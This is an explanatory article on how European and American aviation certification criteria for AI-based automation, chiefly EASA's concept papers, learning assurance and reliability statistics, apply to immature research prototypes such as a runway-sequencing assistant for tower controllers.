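# Applying safety certification criteria to immature prototypes of advanced automation

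## What do certification and technology maturity mean?

Safety certification is an authority's legal recognition that a product, service, person or organisation meets the applicable requirements. Certification criteria assume a finished product with a settled design and test results. Advanced automation, including automation that relies on artificial intelligence (AI), reaches that state only after a long period of research. During this research, the team chooses what data the system learns from, what the human operator sees and who makes the final decision. These choices largely determine whether an authority could later approve the system. Applying certification criteria to an immature prototype means checking the prototype against those criteria while the team can still change these choices.

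Most of the detailed work on the subject comes from European civil aviation. Its main regulator is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which works under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (2018), the Union's basic law on civil aviation. Aviation has a long history of strict certification but so far uses very little AI. Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026), in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, report that the only AI-based systems in operational use in cockpits and air traffic control rooms are tools for tasks that are not critical to safety, such as weather prediction.

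### How certification works

The applicant for certification is usually the company that designs a product or the organisation that wants to use it. The certifying authority publishes what it expects the applicant to show, the applicant collects evidence, and the authority examines it and grants or refuses approval.

The authority sets out what it expects as a list of objectives, each stating one thing that the applicant must achieve or show. The first objective in EASA's concept paper of March 2024, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, is that the applicant should identify everyone who will interact with the system, along with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise. (Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program's behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote.) A later objective is to produce a concept of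 operations, which describes from the users' point of view how people will work with the system.

A means of compliance is a method that the authority accepts for showing that an applicant has met an objective. For the concept of operations, EASA's suggested means describes what the document should contain: the users and their tasks, the split of those tasks between human and machine, the operating limits, and scenarios that include cases where the system performs badly. An applicant who follows an accepted means knows roughly what the authority expects. Without one, the applicant has to argue for their own method. Research projects can propose methods, but EASA is responsible for developing means of compliance, as Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues point out in *HUCAN*. The means in the 2024 paper are only "anticipated", and the whole paper is guidance to prepare for future rules.

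Evidence can be about the product, such as test results, or about how people made it. Nobody can test complex software on every possible input, so authorities also ask for evidence that the developers followed a disciplined process for finding and correcting errors in requirements, design and code. Engineers call this development assurance. For components that learn from data, EASA has added a counterpart called learning assurance, which covers the data, the training and the testing of the model.

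How much of this an applicant must do depends on the assurance level, which is the rigour the authority demands in developing and checking a part. The level rises with the harm the part could cause. Aircraft equipment has lettered development assurance levels, with A among the strictest, and air traffic software has its own numbered scale, on which 1 is strict and 4 is mild. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of civil aviation directors, EASA (2026) suggests, for example, that a software tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the same tool's output in a safety-related task without verifying it, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk.

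### What counts as the system

That example covers more than the software, and so does the law on air traffic control. Engineers who build airborne equipment define a system as a combination of items that performs a function. European air traffic rules instead use the term "functional system", which includes procedures and people as well as hardware and software. When a control tower introduces a new tool, the service provider manages this as a change to the functional system, and the competent authority approves the complete change. Separate rules from 2023 cover the equipment itself, which may need a certificate or a declaration of conformity.

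Researchers use the broader term "sociotechnical system" for much the same idea, meaning the automation together with the people, procedures, other equipment and conditions it works with. Stroeve and colleagues insist on the term because they think safety is not an intrinsic property of an AI component. A tool that occasionally gives bad advice may do no harm if the controller notices, but a great deal if the controller has stopped checking, and an assessment of the component alone would miss that difference.

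An operational design domain is the set of conditions for which designers built a system, such as weather, geography, time of day and types of traffic. EASA reserves the phrase for the learned component and calls the conditions for the whole system the "operational domain". The component's domain is more detailed. It lists the range and distribution of each operating parameter and records dependencies, since the permitted range of one parameter may vary with the value of another. For a model that predicts landing times, the parameters might include wind, aircraft type, approach speed and runway direction. Developers use the list to decide what data to collect, and later to recognise inputs the model wasn't prepared for. Both uses depend on the domain being described well, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) says developers get no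 further guidance on how to do so.

### Levels of automation

The level of automation describes how far decisions, actions and authority have passed from the human operator to the system. EASA distinguishes four levels, from 0 to 3, and divides levels 1 to 3 into A and B. SESAR, the European research programme for air traffic management, uses its own scale from 0 to 5. Stroeve and colleagues match the levels of the two scales, except for EASA's level 0, which has no SESAR equivalent in their comparison.

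| EASA level | SESAR level | Who decides and who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0: non-decisional information automation | – | The system gathers and analyses information, with no direct contact with the end user and no link to a decision |
| 1A: human augmentation | 0: low automation | The human takes every decision and keeps full authority |
| 1B: cognitive assistance | 1: decision support | The human decides, with help from the system in weighing the options |
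| 2A: cooperation | 2: resolution support | The system proposes a solution; the human accepts it or finds another, and directs the system in carrying it out |
| 2B: collaboration | 3: conditional automation | The system chooses and acts; the human supervises and can override |
| 3A: advanced automation with a human safeguard | 4: confined automation | The system decides and acts within a set scope; the human steps in if the system requests it |
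| 3B: advanced automation without supervision | 5: full automation | The system decides and acts alone |

"Level 3" is ambiguous without the name of the scale, because SESAR's level 3 is EASA's level 2B. The most important boundary on EASA's scale is between levels 2 and 3. Up to level 2, the human has full oversight and remains accountable for the operation, so EASA considers that existing accountability arrangements still work. At level 3, the system has full authority and the human is remote or absent. EASA's 2024 paper covers only levels up to 2, but a proposed third issue, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until August 2026, also covers level 3.

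A design's level of automation has no fixed relation to how finished the design is. A fully automatic system may exist only as a sketch on paper, while a modest advisory tool may have been in service for years.

### Technology and human readiness

NASA developed the technology readiness levels (TRLs) to measure maturity in nine steps, from basic principles to proven use, and research programmes in many fields have adopted them. TRLs describe the equipment but not the people who will use it. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional body, found that many development programmes had neglected the fit between equipment and users. In 2021 it published a parallel standard of nine human readiness levels (HRLs), which describe how ready a technology is for use by its intended users in the intended setting.

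| Level | Technology readiness (TRL) | Human readiness (HRL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observation of basic principles | Observation of basic principles of human behaviour and performance |
| 2 | A technology concept or application | Human-centred concepts and guidelines |
| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical function, by analysis and experiment | Requirements for human performance and for interaction with the technology |
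| 4 | Validation of components in a laboratory | Modelling, tests of partial tasks and comparison of design options |
| 5 | Validation of components in a relevant environment | Evaluation of prototypes in realistic simulations of partial tasks |
| 6 | Demonstration of a prototype in a relevant environment | A mature human-system design, with a demonstration in high-fidelity simulation or the real setting |
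| 7 | Demonstration of a prototype in an operational environment | Full tests in the operational environment with representative users |
| 8 | A complete system that has passed its qualification tests | Full tests and approval of the complete system in mission operations |
| 9 | Success in real missions | Success across the whole range of operations, with systematic monitoring |

Levels 1 to 3 cover research, 4 to 6 cover increasingly realistic demonstrations, and 7 to 9 cover full-scale testing, production and deployment. A "relevant" environment, such as a good tower simulator, resembles the real one in the respects that matter. An "operational" environment is the real one, in this case the tower itself. The standard advises teams to keep their levels on the two scales close together, because a gap creates risks for the programme. For example, an algorithm may perform well at TRL 6 before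 any controller has tried to work with its display.

An early prototype is a system at about TRL 2 to 6. Systems within that range differ widely. HAIKU, a European research project on AI assistants for aviation, worked on six systems. Five were within the range, and the sixth, a dashboard for analysing airport incidents, was already at TRL 7. The least mature, a traffic coordinator for drones and air taxis, was at TRL 2 and contained no AI. The researchers simulated it with the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a person behind the scenes plays the part of the machine. The coordinator also aimed for the highest level of automation of the six, 3A.

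### The customary order

Research projects usually take a new concept from TRL 2 to TRL 6 and approach the regulator afterwards. Lanzi and colleagues, whose project HUCAN developed an alternative, say this sequence causes rework and delay. Full-scale trials come at TRL 7, approval comes at about TRL 8, and at TRL 9 the authority oversees the system in service. Before that, the people who decide whether a project moves up a level are mostly funders, research managers and manufacturers. They may ask whether the idea deserves more money, not whether it could satisfy an authority. The order has some logic, because an authority has little to examine while a design barely exists, and a concept that fails in the laboratory never needs approval.

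Another HAIKU prototype shows how much a team has decided by the end of the research phase. The Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA) advises tower controllers at Alicante, a single-runway airport in Spain, on the order of landings and take-offs. A machine-learning model predicts how many seconds remain until an arriving aircraft lands. A conventional optimisation program then works out a runway sequence, and the controller's display marks any change with blinking numbers and a short reason, such as an aircraft approaching too fast. The team tried ISA in eight sessions with tower controllers in a full-scope training simulator. Stroeve and colleagues judge that it worked well enough to be past TRL 5 and HRL 5 but, with a list of improvements from the sessions still to make, had not yet reached level 6 on either scale.

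By then the developers had trained ISA on about 1,000 hours of simulator exercises, with some 10,000 landings and 10,000 departures, all specific to Alicante. The model has learned only from this simulated traffic, whatever operating conditions the team may write into its documents, and Stroeve and colleagues warn that it may not cope with the variations of real operations.

ISA also divides authority between the controller and the machine, at EASA's level 2A. A controller who disagrees with a proposal clears a different aircraft, and ISA rearranges the sequence to fit. If the controller does nothing, the blinking stops after ten seconds and the new order stays on the display. No aircraft moves without the controller's clearance, so the human has the final say. But the machine's order becomes the default, and a controller who was looking out of the window may mistake it for the old one. A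 certification authority could reasonably ask whether ten seconds of blinking gives the controller a fair chance to check the proposal, which is the human's role at level 2A.

The team could still change either choice, but the display, the trained model and the simulator results now depend on both. Stroeve and colleagues argue that considering certification objectives from the early stages gives a team useful feedback on choices like these and builds up documents that can later support its application. Like Lanzi and colleagues, they also warn that leaving the objectives until late risks an expensive redesign or a system that is never approved.

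## What do today's criteria for AI in aviation ask?

A team checking a prototype such as ISA against certification objectives today works mainly from Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024. EASA has since published a proposal for formal specifications (November 2025) and a draft of Issue 03 (June 2026), but neither is final. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking, names Issue 02 as the basis for the new rules. The objectives in Issue 02 are therefore the best available guide to what an authority will eventually want.

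### The four blocks of Issue 02

EASA sorts the objectives into four "building blocks". The first, trustworthiness analysis, has 21 objectives. The applicant describes the system and its users, classifies its level of automation, and assesses its safety, information security and ethics. EASA wants every applicant to complete this analysis in full, however modest the application.

Of the 63 objectives in the AI assurance block, 54 concern how developers specify, train, check and install a model. The other nine concern explaining, monitoring and recording the model's behaviour, mostly for engineers, authorities and accident investigators.

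The human factors block has at least 28 objectives concerning the people who use the system in operation. These cover topics such as the explanations users receive, how users share tasks with the system, and what happens when the user or the system makes a mistake.

The last block, safety risk mitigation, is only two pages long. EASA includes it because some models may stay partly opaque whatever the developers do. An applicant who cannot satisfy every objective on assurance and human factors must address the remaining risk another way, perhaps by adding a conventional backup for the model.

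### What makes the list longer or shorter

The AI level and the assurance level determine which objectives apply. EASA marks each objective with the lowest AI level at which it applies. Some apply from level 1A upwards, others only from 1B or 2A, and some only at 2B. A tool that leaves every decision to the human must therefore meet fewer objectives than one that chooses and acts under supervision.

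For each objective at each assurance level, EASA says that the applicant should satisfy it, should satisfy it "with independence" (somebody other than the developer does the checking), or may decide whether to satisfy it. The assurance level is largely separate from the AI level. For example, a level 1A display that only highlights other aircraft could still be critical to safety if pilots depend on it.

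The strictest requirements on the list are theoretical for now, because EASA will not yet accept machine learning in the most critical parts. It has little operational experience with its own guidance and lacks means of compliance for some of the hardest objectives. Models that learn from labelled examples are allowed up to level C in airborne equipment and level 3 in air traffic software. Models that learn from unlabelled data are limited to D and 4, the mildest levels in EASA's table. EASA also forbids the customary practice of giving a part a lower assurance level because the rest of the system protects against its failure.

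Technical maturity does not affect which objectives apply. EASA's chapter on proportionality gives AI level and criticality as the main criteria for adjusting the objectives, and its table uses only those two. A sketch at TRL 2 and a finished product at TRL 8 therefore have the same objectives if they share an AI level and an assurance level. EASA allows for the immaturity of the field as a whole, which is the reason for the ceiling, and it concedes that current technology may fall short of some objectives. But it does not reduce the objectives for an applicant whose own design is immature. This is understandable, since the objectives describe what an authority needs at approval.

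Some people in the industry see a gap here. EUROCAE, the European body that writes technical standards for aviation, announced in *Broadcast 24* (2026) that it had set up a working group on a "Certification Readiness Level". Its call for experts describes the aim as a global framework for emerging aviation technologies.

### Three objectives taken apart

Nearly all of EASA's objectives begin with "The applicant should", and the duty falls on the applicant even when the objective is about a controller's understanding or a pilot's mistakes. Depending on the objective, the applicant should produce a document, build a function, take a measurement or obtain a result that only trials with people can provide.

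Under Objective EXP-05, the applicant should design the system so that it can monitor whether its inputs lie within the boundaries for which the developers guarantee its performance. EASA specifies that these boundaries cover both the range of each input and its distribution. In ISA's case, an aircraft approaching far faster than any in the training data would fall outside the range. A month with twice the usual share of heavy aircraft might stay within every range but still differ from the distribution in the training data. Evidence would include the list of boundaries, the monitor itself, and tests in which engineers feed it inputs from both sides of each boundary. Under EXP-08, the system must also record the monitor's output.

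EXP-11 calls for clear explanations to the end user. EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, with suitable detail and timing, on how the system produces its results. ISA's developers can show from the code that the display gives a reason for each change, but they need to test it with controllers to show that a busy controller understands the reason. They might stop a simulator session just after a change, ask each controller why the order changed, and compare the answers with the real cause. "Clear" has no set threshold, so the applicant has to propose how many controllers should understand, and how quickly, and then persuade the authority that this is enough.

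Under HF-28, the system should tolerate its users' errors. More user training would not be enough, because the objective concerns the design. An applicant would need a list of plausible errors, a trial that provokes them, and results showing that the operation stays safe. For ISA, the trial would have to include controllers who miss the blinking and show whether they notice the new runway order before they clear an aircraft.

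### Learning assurance step by step

Engineers can trace each piece of code in conventional software to a requirement, but they cannot do the same for the numerical values that determine a trained model's behaviour, because the training process sets them. EASA's substitute is learning assurance, which it defines as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting component should meet its requirements at a specified level of performance and work on data that was not used in training.

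EASA applies the process to an "AI/ML constituent", which consists of one or more models together with the ordinary software or hardware that prepares their inputs and handles their outputs. In ISA, the model that predicts landing times would belong to a constituent, while the optimisation program that works out the runway sequence could go through conventional assurance. EASA draws the process as a W, or two Vs side by side. The first V leads from requirements through data and training to a verified model, and the second leads from that model to a verified product.

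The developers first write down what the constituent must do, including its safety and security requirements, and define the parameters of its operational design domain. They also set data quality requirements for the training and testing data. Then they validate all of these, meaning they check that the requirements themselves are right. If later work produces new requirements, the developers pass them back to the people responsible for the safety assessment, who may have assumed something different.

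In the next step, data management, the developers collect data that fit the design domain, check the labels, and document every cleaning or conversion step. They divide the data into a training set for training the model, a validation set for choosing between versions during training, and a test set kept apart for the final checks. If test data leak into training, a model can score well because it was trained on the answers.

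Under objective DM-08, the applicant then verifies that the design domain and the data sets are appropriate, and under LM-16 confirms that verification of the trained model is complete. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that the domain has no safety gaps, and suggests dividing the parameter space into small cells, or hypercubes, to see how densely the data fill it.

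Filling the cells is difficult because each added parameter multiplies their number. Suppose ISA's team divided wind, approach speed and aircraft type into ten bands each and distinguished two runway directions. The roughly 10,000 simulated landings would then be spread over 2,000 cells, an average of five per cell. If the team added visibility and the distance to the aircraft ahead, also in ten bands each, there would be 200,000 cells and only one landing for every twenty cells. The team could exclude combinations that never occur, but would have to justify each exclusion.

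Before training, the developers record their choices: the type of model, the learning algorithm, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, and the acceptable levels of performance and stability. Setting these levels in advance keeps the team from choosing them to fit its results. After training, the developers document the outcome and examine any later optimisation, such as removing parts of the model to make it faster.

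To verify the trained model, the applicant should measure its performance on the test set and also show that it is stable throughout the design domain and robust in adverse conditions. Stability here means roughly that small changes in the input do not cause large changes in the output. Under Objective LM-04, the applicant should also provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which are limits on how much worse the model may do on new data than on the data its developers used. Under LM-14, the applicant checks these bounds against the test set.

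Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, illustrates what such a bound involves. If a fixed model is tested on *n* independent cases, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the true rate at which its predictions miss by more than an agreed margin lies within √(ln(2/*δ*) / 2*n*) of the measured rate. With 10,000 test landings and a *δ* of 1 per cent, this comes to 1.6 percentage points, so a measured rate of 2 per cent would support a claim that the true rate is no more than about 3.6 per cent. Reducing the 1.6 points to 0.1 would take about 2.6 million landings. Sharper formulas need less data when misses are rare, but all of them assume that the test cases come from the same population as the real ones. Simulated landings therefore cannot support a bound for real traffic unless the team can show that the two are alike.

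The last step is integration. Developers train the model on powerful computers, and engineers then usually convert it for the different hardware and software in a cockpit or tower. EASA calls the converted version the inference model. The applicant should show that the conversion has not harmed the model's properties, assess the differences between the two platforms, and repeat the tests of performance, stability and robustness. Engineers then test the inference model inside the complete constituent and verify each requirement from the first step.

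The European Union's Horizon Europe programme has funded research into how applicants could do all this. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the two-year Machine Learning Application Approval project, which EASA managed for the European Commission. According to EASA, the project aimed to identify concrete means of compliance for learning assurance. It covered generalisation, the completeness of data and the robustness of models, which are also the areas where Issue 02 is hardest to satisfy.

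### What the draft Issue 03 would change

EASA's June 2026 draft covers level 3 automation and further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from an explicit store of knowledge. EASA had warned in Issue 02 that work on level 3 would probably increase the number of objectives.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the draft's opening chapters, describes the same four blocks, with human factors renamed "human-centred design". It also describes a version of learning assurance for systems that reason from stored knowledge. The draft covers large language models, under strict limits on criticality. For level 3, EASA proposes oversight either by a remote human, who may step in when the system raises an alert, or by a separate oversight system.

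The draft also introduces a "net safety benefit", which would let an EASA board lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the applicant shows that the system makes operations safer overall. The board could not do this for the most catastrophic failures or go below a fixed floor. This would be a considerable change from Issue 02, which allows no reduction for items inside an AI constituent. EASA would also let applicants gather experience in "shadow operations", where a system processes real data without controlling anything. This gives some credit for growing experience, but only to a system complete enough to run beside a live operation, so it would do little for a prototype at TRL 3.

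### Where the documents stand

Neither version of the concept paper is law. EASA says Issue 02 provides a set of usable objectives but not "definitive or detailed guidance", and does not guarantee approval to applicants who follow it. At the start of December 2026, EASA still listed Issue 03 as "proposed", nearly four months after comments closed.

The guidance can still become binding in a particular project through a special condition, which EASA can write when a product has features that the existing specifications do not cover. The applicant then has to meet that condition to gain approval. In its AI roadmap of May 2023, EASA reported that it was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions.

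EASA published its formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains draft "detailed specifications" for trustworthy AI, along with acceptable means of compliance and guidance. EASA presents them as aviation's response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. They cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people (level 1) or cooperate with them (level 2). Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* notes that the requirements are not tied to any particular technology. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) adds that EASA wants to leave room for "controlled experimentation" in lower-risk areas, an allowance that also depends on risk rather than maturity.

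The consultation ended on 10 March 2026, and the specifications will not be binding until EASA adopts them. There is no final decision yet in the public record. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments.

The specifications are also generic, so adopting them would leave much of the work undone. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit them into the rules for each branch of aviation, and Ryan still described it as a future step in September. The terms of reference list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks for amendment, from airworthiness and controllers' licences to drones and ground handling. A developer of a tower assistant can read the general requirements in draft, but not yet the changes to air traffic rules that would put them into effect.

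### The industry standard

Authorities often leave the details of a means of compliance to industry standards, and EASA has said it will complete its own anticipated means of compliance partly from such work. The main candidate is a joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The standard covers the development and assurance of aeronautical systems that contain machine learning. EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE International formed the committee for it in 2019, with members from industry, authorities and universities.

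The standard is late. In slides for an August 2025 meeting with the American regulator, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The draft went out for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's current committee page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information, worked use cases and an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require are due in mid-2027.

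EUROCAE (2026) reports that panellists at an April 2026 symposium agreed that ED-324 suits AI's data-driven nature while keeping aviation's level of safety. Their agreement is weak evidence of the standard's quality, since one panellist, Sandrine Serres of Airbus, also chairs the committee. The standard will be better tested when applicants outside the committee try to use it and an authority has to judge the results.

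### The American approach

In the United States, by contrast, the *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is a ten-page statement of terms and principles with no numbered objectives. It concerns aircraft and their pilots or operators, so a tool such as ISA, which is for tower controllers, would fall outside it.

EASA assigns an AI level to a system, whereas the FAA classifies each automated task, because it considers a phrase like "autonomous aircraft" too broad to yield requirements. The FAA uses four categories, and one aircraft may contain all of them. Assistive automation helps a pilot who performs the task. Supervised automation can perform the task, but the pilot has to watch and be able to take over. Alternative automation needs no supervision while it operates, though the pilot may have to do the task in conditions the automation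 cannot handle. With autonomous automation, the pilot has no means of performing the task, so the automation must behave properly in all possible conditions.

The category affects how reliable the equipment must be and what qualifications the pilot needs. As in Europe, assurance becomes more rigorous as risk rises, and the FAA's principles include no separate scale for technical maturity. They also leave open many of the questions that EASA's objectives address. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report on American research from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence.

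The two regulators also disagree about vocabulary. The FAA tells designers to avoid words such as "teaming" and "assistant" because it considers automation a tool and holds that treating it as a person gives pilots a wrong idea of what it can do. EASA calls level 2 "human-AI teaming" in Issue 02.

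## Why are fixed criteria hard to apply to early prototypes?

EASA's objectives are the same for a sketch as for a finished product, so a team can check a prototype against them at any time. But many objectives depend on things a prototype lacks, such as a settled design or a long test record, and some will have changed by the time the product is ready. Early checks are still useful, but their results mean less than they would for a finished product.

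### The design is still open

An assessor needs to know what the system is, where it will work and what its users will do, but at TRL 2 or 3 the team may not have decided. Suppose a team has 10,000 simulated landings in clear weather and hasn't settled whether its tool should also work in fog. The data could be ample for a tool used only in clear weather but badly deficient for one that must also work in fog. In *Towards certifiable AI in aviation*, Bello, Geißler and colleagues (2024) treat a precise operational design domain as a prerequisite for complete and representative data sets.

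The human's role may be equally unsettled, and the AI level depends on that role. In *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation*, a 2024 conference paper from HUCAN, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues applied the EASA and SESAR automation scales to four concepts for managing airspace and capacity. They found the classification ambiguous, particularly for functions that support decisions or make predictions. They were also concerned about concepts that switch between full automation and shared work during operation.

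Contissa, Galli and colleagues (2024) point out in *Innovative approaches to approval and certification*, HUCAN's survey of the field, that EASA's AI level stays fixed at the system's peak capability. A team therefore can't say which objectives apply until it knows what its most automated mode will be.

The best way to handle this is to assess a provisional definition of the prototype. The team lists its assumptions, for example that the tool works only in clear weather and that the controller approves every change, and notes which results depend on which assumption. The assessment may then show the team what it needs to decide. The HUCAN conference paper also recommends early assessment to find human factors and liability problems. The results hold only as long as the assumptions do, so somebody has to keep the list up to date.

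### The evidence does not exist yet

A prototype's short test record can prove little about how often it fails. Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour and its failures are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* hours is then e^(−*λn*). Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives *λ* = ln(20)/*n*, or about 3/*n*, which is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after *n* hours without a failure. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that this kind of confidence means, if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of a record with no failures would be at most 5 per cent.

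Suppose a prototype tower assistant has run for 1,000 hours without a dangerous failure. The 95% upper confidence bound on its dangerous failure rate is then 0.003 per hour, or one failure every 333 hours. If the target is 0.00001 per hour, the team needs about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure. A simulator staffed by controllers for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, provides 2,000 hours a year, so the test would take 150 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 474,000 hours.

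Stricter targets require impractically long tests. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. Testing until one failure occurred would take, on average, more than a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

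Butler and Finelli also examined two possible ways around the problem. One is to extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers remove bugs. They fitted a model of this trend to data from an earlier experiment. For one program, it predicted that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The other is redundancy, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote on each output. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, independently of each other, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make similar mistakes, so their versions may not fail independently. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than independence would predict.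 Proving that shared failures are rare enough would again take an impossibly long test. Butler and Finelli concluded that industry must either relax its reliability targets or give up on demonstrating them by experiment.

Their argument concerns failure rates below one in 10 million per hour. The tower assistant's target is in the range they call "moderate", where testing is expensive but sometimes feasible. If the assistant were pure software, 100 copies running day and night could complete 300,000 hours of testing in 125 days. But much of the risk lies in how controllers respond to its advice, and controllers can't work around the clock or faster than real time.

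### What prior knowledge can add

The main statistical response is conservative Bayesian inference, which combines test results with what an assessor already has reason to believe. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a complete "prior", a probability for every possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. Few assessors can justify a complete prior, and when the tests produce no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on details of the prior that the assessor more or less made up.

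Zhao and colleagues ask for much less. The assessor might state only that they are 90 per cent confident that the failure rate is below some engineering goal. The method then considers every prior consistent with that statement and reports the least favourable result. For a prior confidence *θ* that the rate is no higher than a goal *ε*, and a required limit *p* above that goal, the worst-case confidence in meeting the limit after *n* clean hours is

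*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*].

Suppose the tower assistant's developers aimed for a failure rate of 0.000001 per hour and have good grounds for 90 per cent confidence that they achieved it. They would then need about 83,000 failure-free hours to be 95 per cent confident of meeting the target of 0.00001. That is far fewer than 300,000, though the comparison is loose because Bayesian confidence is a probability about the failure rate itself. But 83,000 hours is still out of reach for a research project, and the 1,000 hours the developers have would raise their confidence only from 90 to 90.1 per cent.

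The method is more useful for less strict targets. With a limit of 0.001 per hour, a goal of 0.0001 and the same 90 per cent prior confidence, it needs about 830 clean hours, compared with 3,000 under the 3/*n* rule, so the existing record would be enough.

Either way, developers must justify their prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest using verification results, the record of similar systems, and simple safety subsystems that engineers can check by conventional methods. An early prototype has little such evidence. If the developers of the tower assistant could justify only 50 per cent confidence, they would need about 327,000 hours to meet the strict target, which is no improvement.

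A more practical reply is to require less evidence at each stage. Airliners also enter service without a test record that covers their whole working life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives rough figures of 1,000 test flights before certification and 100 million to a billion flights over the life of an aircraft type. It argues that an authority initially needs confidence only in the first six months or so, with a small fleet. Safe operation during those months then supports confidence in the next period, with more aircraft. By the same reasoning, a prototype's evidence needs to justify only the next step, such as a supervised trial in which a controller can ignore the tool. I think this is the right standard for a research project, though the project still has to know what the later steps will require.

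Test hours are also weaker evidence when they are repetitive or poorly recorded. Repeating the same twenty simulator exercises does not produce independent tests, and Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that assuming independence can make a reliability claim extremely optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that record failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers. Even a cautious assessor could draw dangerously optimistic conclusions from such logs. Both problems take little effort to avoid if the team plans its trials and logs early.

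### Changes void earlier evidence

A test record applies to the version the team tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires tests that support a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. Bello and colleagues say that any change to a neural network after developers freeze it reopens the entire qualification process.

If the developers of the tower assistant retrain its model after 1,000 clean hours, the new version has a record of zero hours, and the 3/*n* rule gives no bound. If ten successive versions each run for 1,000 clean hours, the total is 10,000 hours, but the bound for the latest version is still 0.003 per hour. It would be 0.0003 if one version had run for all 10,000 hours. Frequent changes are normal in research, so a productive team may never build up a long record for any version.

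Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much an old system's record should count when assessing its replacement. Using the old system's estimated reliability as the prior for the new one gives predictions that are too optimistic, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is better. Still, discarding all the old evidence seems wasteful when the new version is probably better.

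The simplest case shows how much the assessor's doubt matters. Suppose the old system is known to fail with probability *p* each time it must act, and the assessor has confidence *c* that the new one is no worse. Before any tests of the new system, its expected failure probability could be as high as 1 − *c*(1 − *p*). If the old system fails once in 1,000 demands and the assessor is 90 per cent confident, this comes to about 10 per cent, because the remaining doubt allows for a new system that always fails. A few tests would rule out a system that bad. Still, the old version's good record is weak evidence about the new one if nobody can estimate how likely the retraining was to make things worse.

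Old evidence also loses value when only the operating conditions change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) modelled an unchanged self-driving car that moves from winter to summer traffic in the same city. They assumed 90 per cent confidence that summer was no more dangerous than winter. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure could replace only about 120 summer ones. They left changes to the car's software for future work.

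Another response is to put the safety-critical work in parts that rarely change. Contissa and colleagues describe a "simplex" architecture, in which a monitor watches the learned function and a switch hands control to a simpler backup if something looks wrong. The team can then retrain the learned function without rebuilding the other parts. This preserves only some of the safety evidence because, as Zhao and colleagues caution, changing the model also changes which failures the safety subsystem has to catch.

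Some evidence is still valid after retraining. If the display stays the same, a trial of whether controllers notice its signals probably still applies. A team that records which part of the system each result depends on can rerun just the affected tests.

### The criteria are still drafts

When Bello and colleagues wrote their survey in 2024, they expected EASA's guidance for level 3 in 2025, but even the draft did not appear until June 2026. A team building a level 3 system in the meantime, such as HAIKU's traffic coordinator, had to guess what EASA would want.

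Changes can also make criteria more lenient. A team might have abandoned a design because it could not reach the assurance level in the 2024 guidance, although the "net safety benefit" in the 2026 draft could have made the design acceptable. Guidance outside EASA is also unfinished. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) describes initiatives from several authorities and standards bodies as fragmented and exploratory.

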